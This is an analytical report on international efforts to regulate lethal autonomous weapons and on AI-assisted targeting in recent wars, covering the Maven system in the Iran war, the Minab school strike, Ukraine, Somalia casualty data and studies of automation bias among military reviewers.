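This drone would still fall outside the ban if it had no recall button, or if it could learn in flight but still looked for soldiers. Even a drone that often mistook farmers for soldiers might escape the ban, because its makers could say they had given it a specific kind of target. To break China's rule, an army would have to build a machine that kills whoever it meets, cannot be switched off and keeps acquiring abilities nobody expected, and that machine would be about as dangerous to the army as to its enemy.

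The ICRC's proposal, by contrast, would ban the woodland drone in every version, because it targets people.

China's test would also allow some weapons already in service. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at the source without anyone approving the particular target. It attacks only radars and does not learn, so it lacks at least two of the five traits.

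China gives a military reason for drawing the line there. In its paper, China divides an attack into stages, such as observing, deciding and acting, and argues that autonomy at some stages does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. It says general bans or restrictions could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It also says autonomy helps weapons adapt and survive on the battlefield. This position lets China support a ban in principle without giving up the uses it values.

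The offer may still have been sincere. China named the protocol on blinding lasers as its model, and that ban is also narrow. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Negotiators often start with a weapon nobody wants to defend. Unlike China's proposal, though, the laser protocol banned weapons that companies could build and armies might have bought.

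China's rules for "acceptable" weapons could matter more than its ban. Acceptable weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would rule out sending a drone to hunt for targets where jamming has cut its radio link. That is stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which requires supervision only as far as feasible. But China wants each country to choose its own measures, so an army could decide what "at any time" means. A drone that hunts only soldiers but cannot be recalled fits neither category, because it lacks some of the five traits of a banned weapon and is not always under human control. The paper does not explain how such a drone should be treated.

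China may now be less interested in even this ban. In a paper for the convention's annual meeting, China (2025) supported more expert talks and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but didn't mention a prohibition. In September 2026 its delegate told the experts that China had made concessions but still had concerns about the draft. China then joined the consensus on their report. The experts' description of an autonomous weapon is much wider than China's five traits. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), it covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which would include the woodland drone. But China can accept this description without agreeing to ban those weapons, because it only determines which weapons the talks are about.

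### Promises without a treaty

The United States launched its own voluntary text in The Hague in February 2023. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states promise to use military AI lawfully and within a responsible human chain of command. They should also review and test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, which makes its scope broader than that of the treaty Guterres wants.

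By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). The number reached 58 a year later, but China, Russia and India had not endorsed it. The declaration has no inspectors or complaints procedure, so a state that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

The endorsing states have mostly held meetings. They gathered in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes exchanges between experts, shared practices and help for states with less experience. Officers who have never tested a machine-learning system can learn a lot from those who have, but examples of an army changing or giving up a weapon because of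 the declaration are much harder to find.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit, and its closing statement was not legally binding, as the IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported. More than 50 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the next text, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

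At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security" (quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*), so a state could comply without publishing anything.

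Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text, though at least one of them had endorsed each of the two earlier texts, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Legal caution does not easily explain their refusal, because the text creates no legal duties. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* recounts that a Beijing Daily reporter attributed the American decision to strategic considerations, but this was the reporter's interpretation, published in a Chinese government newspaper.

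More states later signed REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and Spain's foreign ministry lists 45 on its page for the declaration. They include Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, which diplomats in Geneva counted among the opponents of binding rules. France, Germany, Austria and Pakistan are also listed. Russia, India and Israel are not, and neither is Latvia, which chaired the Security Council's debate in November.

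The signatories have had less than a year to act on the A Coruña text, which made putting the principles into practice a priority. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, led discussions at the summit on how to do that (UNIDIR, 2026). RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and thinks any future one should do more than produce another document.

### Whether habits become law

Voluntary rules have sometimes led to treaties. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, and four years later many of them became binding in the Outer Space Treaty. States had time to get used to the rules before being bound by them. The same could happen with military AI. A country that has already hired people to test its systems and trained lawyers to review them would spend less to comply with a treaty, and its officers would have fewer habits to change.

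But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the space treaty. The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, which states adopted in 2002, is still voluntary. Its members promise to notify each other before they launch a missile, so a voluntary text can be useful for decades without becoming law. The military AI texts look more like the missile code for now, since the United States and China would not sign even the mildest version in 2026.

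Customary international law can also bind states without a treaty. It develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If governments that endorse a voluntary text test every drone but insist that they do so as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation, their testing is weak evidence of a customary rule.

Some direct evidence supports the fear that nonbinding rules will replace law. The United States proposed its nonbinding guidelines in Geneva while other states were asking for treaty negotiations. Work on such rules also takes up diplomats' limited time, and a government that has endorsed a declaration can tell its parliament that it has already acted.

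Yet Austria and Pakistan want a treaty and still signed the A Coruña text, so they evidently think the two are compatible. The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI from their summits to the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on it in December 2024. SIPRI notes that governments have paid more attention since 2023 to military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The summits probably helped to bring targeting software into discussions that had long been about killer robots. That is a gain, because the Geneva talks were never likely to produce rules for such software.

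The replacement argument is strongest where governments present guidelines as the final result, as the American proposal seemed to do. It is weaker against France's hybrid, because a state could not accept the voluntary part without the binding one. The hybrid's value depends on what France would put in the binding part. If that part only repeated the ban on attacking civilians, every new safeguard would be optional.

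Promises are also easier to abandon than treaties. In 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join the United States in setting norms for military AI. Three years later, under another president, the United States did not sign the text in A Coruña. States can leave treaties too, but the five countries leaving the landmine ban each had to give formal notice, explain their reasons to the other members and wait six months before the rules stopped applying to them.

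## How AI targeting is used in current wars

Software that recommends targets is the best-documented form of AI-enabled targeting in current wars. Voluntary texts such as the American declaration cover this software, but the treaty António Guterres wants would not cover most of it. Guterres told the Security Council that today's conflicts had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, but he named no war. The evidence supports his claim for Iran and, to a lesser degree, for Ukraine. Reports from Sudan describe deadly drone attacks but do not show that AI was involved.

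Armies use AI in attacks in at least two ways. Some software proposes targets for a person to approve or reject, and some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has picked. There is much less reliable evidence of lethal autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a drone strike was automated. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot flew the drone all the way, locked it on to the truck or let it search for a target by itself. To find out, an investigator would need the drone's records or an honest account from its crew. Companies may exaggerate what their drones can do alone in order to sell them, and governments accused of killing civilians have a reason to play it down.

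### Maven and the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The total reached 13,000 after about a month. Hudson writes in the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

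Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, found that the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours than the American-led coalition did in the first six months of its earlier bombing campaign against Islamic State, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme with Google as its technology partner. Google left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, describes two main parts of the system. Computer-vision models, trained on images from drones and other sensors, detect objects such as vehicles. A single screen combines drone video, radar, satellite pictures and text.

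An officer using Maven can plan a strike by clicking and dragging on a screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and compare the fuel and munitions each attack would need. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* adds that Maven reportedly also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike before it presents options to a human operator.

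AI did not necessarily find all of the thousand targets struck with Maven's help. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists that military lawyers examine and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has built up over decades. The Decoder, however, reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if the software took known sites from old lists and ranked them.

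The pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone reviewed each target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven people working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each target, and reviewers could have checked many of the targets before the war began. The Pentagon has not published how long the reviews took.

American commanders say AI supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but does not control it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Iran's ambassador to the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council on 24 November that the United States and Israel had used AI as an instrument of aggression in two wars, in June 2025 and February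 2026. Guterres had not named the conflict, and Darzi's complaint was as much about the attack on Iran as about the use of AI.

Faster targeting does not seem to have brought victory in the war so far. O'Connor writes that Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

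### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other counts range from about 150 to 175. Four months later, the American news agency AP (2026) investigated the strike but could not establish how many munitions had hit the school or find a complete list of the dead.

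The first reports on the cause of the strike pointed to human error, although critics rushed to blame AI in the days after it, Albergotti writes. Human Rights Watch cited a New York Times report on the military's preliminary findings that the school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base and that officers had set the target coordinates from outdated data. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command, asked in March whether AI had played a role, declined to comment because of the investigation.

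Later reports raised more doubts about the software. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, wrote that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that no one saw the note and the military's systems did not communicate with one another. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts.

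Bloomberg then reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline puts more of the blame on AI than the investigators' list of causes does. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

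These accounts may be compatible, despite their headlines. An old record may have listed the building as part of a naval base, Maven may have recommended it as a target because of that record, and a person may have approved it without checking again. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to compare old pictures with new ones. Albergotti writes that reviewers could ask for such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

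The Pentagon has not released its findings, so public knowledge of AI's role comes from leaks. A UN fact-finding mission did not settle what that role was, but it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because US forces targeted the building without verifying what it was. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for the campaigning news site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure "beyond mere negligence". The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

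If Petraeus is right, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike.

### Ukraine and Russia

Kakissis (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones. Much of the software deals with jamming. It helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course when the enemy disrupts their signals, according to *Без GPS и постоянной связи*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН.

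Target recognition can do more than keep a drone on the vehicle its pilot has chosen. Russia uses AI to recognise targets and plan drone routes, according to the Ukrainian report *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (DSnews.ua, 2026). Ukrainian forces are well placed to know because they can examine crashed Russian drones, but they also have a reason to overstate Russia's capabilities. Russia is open about its interest in military AI, and its position paper on the subject praises the technology's accuracy.

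Ukraine's air force says Ukraine also uses AI, including in automated turrets, according to DSnews.ua. Turrets that fire at incoming drones would resemble the ship's gun that the ICRC would leave legal, even if nobody approved each burst. The air force's statement does not make clear whether Ukrainian crews approve each burst.

The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is suggestive at best. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's report on Ukraine's use of AI for Radio Svoboda, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, is headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, or roughly "Found it, hit it. No operator any more". Yet the report also quotes someone who says the AI can see a target from a kilometre away, before the user does, and puts a box around it, which is only useful if someone is watching the screen. The headline and the quotation may describe two different systems, or two stages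 of one attack.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned in the autumn of 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis. His warning implies that he did not think AI was already doing so.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. In the quoted remarks, he gave no figure for how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, which matters more for civilians than how many targets it misses.

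*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, as saying that drones account for most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. That includes casualties from drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure AI-enabled targeting.

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's dilemma as how to balance survival, autonomy and ethics. A country under invasion can reasonably accept risks it would refuse in peacetime, but many of the people living near the front, where Ukraine's drones operate, are its own citizens, so it has its own strong interest in knowing the targeting error rate.

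### Gaza, Lebanon and Sudan

Israel was the first to use AI targeting systems at scale, in Gaza between 2023 and 2025, according to BISI, a British research group. BISI stresses that this differed fundamentally from using them against a state with organised armed forces. A naval base is fixed and appears on maps, whereas a fighter in Gaza may sleep at home among relatives. The software therefore has to infer who he is from indirect signs, and a strike on him can kill his family even if the inference is right.

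Lavender, the best-known Israeli system, marked people as suspected fighters, according to 2024 press reports that Israel disputed. This report does not include an estimate of how many people were wrongly marked, because the research did not cover the figures in those reports, the wording of Israel's denial or later findings.

Even a small error rate can put many people on a target list by mistake. If software marked a hypothetical 10,000 people and 5 per cent of them were not fighters, the list would include 500 people wrongly. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each name would get through it in about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The 500 is not a death toll, because the officer may remove some of them and the army may never attack others. The figure also depends on who counts as a fighter. An army that includes police officers or cooks will calculate a lower error rate than a lawyer who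 excludes them.

The evidence for Lebanon is even thinner. Deen lists it among the wars in which armies increasingly deploy "autonomous weapons — particularly drones", but many drones have a pilot throughout the flight, and the list doesn't show which ones don't.

Drone attacks, such as those in Sudan, are easily confused with AI targeting. Deen cites a UN statement that drone attacks over a single weekend reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, in West Darfur, South Darfur and North Kordofan. Another drone attack hit a health centre in Blue Nile State, where a Red Crescent volunteer was giving first aid. A Sudanese official told the New York Times in October that one attack had killed more than 150 people.

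Nothing in the reports of these attacks indicates that software proposed or chose the targets. A drone pilot can hit a clinic using an ordinary camera. Rules on AI might therefore do little for people in Sudan, who need the warring sides to obey the laws that already protect clinics and governments to stop supplying drones.

### What a proving ground would look like

A war can serve as a testing ground if armies train their models on its data, companies advertise what their products did there, or engineers redesign a system between attacks. There are public examples of all three, though not always from the wars that get the most attention.

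The clearest case of training on war footage comes from Somalia. Engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country, and in December 2017 the United States brought the system to Baledogle airbase, according to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). These descriptions strongly suggest that Somalia served as a testing ground, where the risks were lower for the American mission but not necessarily for Somalis.

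The research found no comparable account of how armies have used data from Iran, Gaza or Ukraine to train targeting models. They have good reason to do so, since a model trained on clean pictures from a firing range may fail to recognize muddy vehicles under nets, but that is weaker evidence than a described case would be.

Companies advertise the use of their products in combat. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2 December 2026) reported that Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tested an AI navigation system for ground robots during a combat mission. In its headline, Militarnyi called this the world's first AI-controlled mission by such a vehicle. The test did not involve targeting, but it shows a manufacturer and a combat unit trying out a product together at the front. Other trials happen away from the fighting. Kakissis's report includes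 a photograph of an operator flying a drone from another company, The Fourth Law, at a test site in central Ukraine.

Palantir promotes Maven as good for civilians as well as soldiers. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In March 2026, during the first weeks of the Iran war, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gave it long-term status. The military had already used Maven for more than eight years, so the decision may not have depended on how it performed in the war.

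Most evidence of rapid redesign concerns plans, such as Hegseth's wish for units to get modified drones soon after an enemy changes its jammers. One possible example in practice comes from the Iran war. According to BISI, the US government decided to label Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, four days after the war began, when Anthropic's model was in use within Maven. Replacing the model would have meant changing part of a targeting system during a bombing campaign.

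Guterres is right that armies are trying out AI in live wars, but they seem to be learning much more about how fast it produces targets than about whom it kills. On a proving ground, by contrast, engineers fire a weapon under known conditions and measure where it lands. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Without that check, he argued, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

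### Accuracy and the number of strikes

AI can make each strike safer for civilians and still increase the number of civilians killed. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month, and 4 per cent of them kill civilians by mistake. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 2 per cent, but uses it to carry out 300 strikes a month. The number of mistaken strikes rises from four to six. If the army had kept to 100 strikes, the number would have fallen to two.

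Before-and-after figures are available only for Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny lists the main figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
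|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes at the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

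However, the figures do not show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these could have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI.

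Chance could also explain part of the result. One strike in seven before Maven is only about nine strikes, and one in five afterwards is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. Shabibi's headline is accurate about the order of events, but it suggests a cause that the data cannot establish. The article is more careful, calling significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible". It also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which undermines the claim that it did.

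According to Pentagon test data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson's book gives similar figures for the first models in unfamiliar terrain, where accuracy was sometimes below 10 per cent. These results are old for AI, and later models may do much better.

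A model's accuracy rate also doesn't measure how often strikes go wrong. A model loses accuracy both when it overlooks a tank and when it labels a school bus as a tank, but only the second mistake puts children in danger. A person may catch that mistake before anyone fires. However, several programs may work in sequence, each relying on the last, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned about in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If each of five steps is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77 per cent of the time.

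Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

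The software correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to judge within moments, during a raid, whether it posed a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have noticed the men. But if the vehicle had been carrying armed fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives, and the report of the raid would have listed it as a success.

### The missing records

The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI. In a partial exception in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The military later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The public does not know whether the software flagged the place where he was killed, or whether an analyst would have chosen it anyway.

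The US military itself may not know which airstrikes used AI. Newswav's article raises the possibility that it does not record this. If so, no later investigation could recover the information, even if the Pentagon wanted to publish it.

Advocates of AI often point to self-driving cars. Albergotti argues that these cars drive more cautiously than people and have far fewer fatal accidents, though he also warns that automation in war could produce deadly errors at scale. Safety researchers can compare the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. A similar comparison in war would require records of how many targets the software proposed, how many of those reviewers rejected, how long each review took and who died in each strike. It would also require records of attacks that officers cancelled because the software detected civilians. Those cancelled attacks are the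 strongest evidence in the software's favour, but they cause no damage that outsiders could find.

The Pentagon could publish some of this without revealing how Maven works, for example yearly totals of strikes with and without AI support and the civilian deaths in each group. Researchers comparing the two groups would still have to account for differences in targets, since commanders may use AI for harder ones, such as moving vehicles, and older methods for bridges and runways.

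## How much human control is enough

If David Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision in Minab, humans were formally in control of the strike that hit the school. Nearly every state says humans must stay in control of weapons, but states disagree about whether a quick approval is enough, how far in advance a person may decide to attack, and how much that person must know about what the weapon will do.

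### The competing wordings

Campaigners want "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that helped popularise the phrase, thinks this requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time and someone who is accountable for the result. A soldier who presses a key without knowing what will follow would not have such control.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means a person must assess the surroundings, decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that its use would be lawful. The weapon can then operate on its own, without manual control.

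The Geneva experts have used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from both vocabularies. A commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, whereas control suggests some power over the weapon afterwards. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary, as "appropriate" does in the American phrase. States have not agreed on what any of these phrases means, but a plain reading of each would require roughly the following.

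| Wording | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | The user understands the weapon and the place where it will operate | A person can intervene in time | Someone answers for the result |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A person judges whether the attack would be lawful | A person supervises if the situation calls for it | No separate duty in the phrase itself |
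| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A person assesses the surroundings and decides how to use the weapon | No general duty to watch or to approve each target | No separate duty in the phrase itself |

The officer in the earlier example, who lets a drone search a farming district for two days, might satisfy the American wording by studying the district carefully and concluding that the drone would be unlikely to hit anything but its target. She would almost certainly fail Article 36's test, because her information would be out of date by the second day. Lawyers could argue either way under the Geneva wording. All three wordings would probably allow a ten-minute flight over empty desert. Choosing one phrase for a treaty would therefore settle little unless states also agreed on limits for the harder cases, such as how long a weapon may search an inhabited area.

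Military officials often describe human control by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop." According to the Congressional Research Service, a human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With an autonomous weapon, a human is on the loop if they can watch and stop the attack, and out of the loop if they can't.

The Pentagon's directive does not apply to software that recommends targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the lack of scrutiny of such software on a flawed assumption that it leaves human judgment intact. Researchers can test that assumption by giving people bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

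### Taking the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. People act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a hay cart that the software has labelled a truck. They also fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when nobody checks whether a building on a target list has become a school.

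The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should take. Both tendencies can lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes* as a case of aversion because the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner.

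Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the experiments, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

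Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to defer to it, though the differences are modest.

However, someone who is guessing may be wise to accept help and change their answer, and the average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much.

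The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

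The cadets also considered whether their adviser had been tested, as an army would want its officers to do. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

The study doesn't prove that military training was the reason, because the cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the civilians and got 77 per cent of answers right in the practice task, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also finished in a median of only 12 minutes, and an officer who has been approving real strikes for ten hours may be less careful.

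The same paper reports that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If the researchers counted those rounds, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept that answer would be recorded as rejecting correct advice.

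*Black Box Warfare*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a more realistic task. It rebuilt a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The study found strong evidence that participants were averse to the software, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explaining the software's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

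The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) appears to summarize the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias and warned that theirs was a single study with clear limitations.

An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), contrasts with the West Point result. It asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when an AI agent disagreed with them at random. The images were hard to judge, which may explain part of the difference, since people who are unsure of what they saw have more reason to follow the AI.

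The common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes has some support, but not from the two studies of military samples. Neither study shows what happens after months of working with software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More accurate software may therefore make its users less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

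### Two hundred targets a day

How many errors a reviewer prevents also depends on the number of targets and the time available. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 200 targets a day for human approval, and 20 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, they approve ten wrong targets a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. If they catch only a tenth, they approve 18 a day, or 540 a month.

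Suppose a full check takes 30 minutes and catches half of the errors, while a quick check takes two minutes and catches a tenth. In a full check, the reviewer compares new pictures with old ones, searches for other information about the building and looks for civilians nearby. Full checks of all 200 targets would take 100 hours, which would require 13 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the army has only four, they have 32 hours between them, enough for full checks of 54 targets and quick checks of the other 146.

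| Proposed targets a day | Full checks | Quick checks | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 0 | About 3 |
| 200 | 54 | 146 | About 16 |
| 400 | 40 | 360 | About 34 |

When the software goes from 200 proposals to 400, the number of wrong approvals more than doubles, because the same four people have to rush more of their checks. The army could hire more reviewers or limit the number of proposals. It could also save the full checks for the riskiest targets, if it can identify them. None of the three diplomatic wordings sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of approvals per person.

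The share of errors caught is not enough to judge a reviewer by either. Someone who rejected half of the proposals at random would catch about half of the errors but would also reject about 90 of the 180 valid targets. So the Israeli participants' reluctance to approve the software's targets doesn't show that they could spot its mistakes. An army could measure that ability by secretly adding proposals with known answers to the list, much as airports test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

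### What a reviewer never sees

More time would not help a reviewer consider options that the software had already removed. *When the world's at stake*, a 2026 article in the American security publication War on the Rocks, distinguishes this "triage trap" from ordinary automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the system presents a single "best" target and the officer never sees the others.

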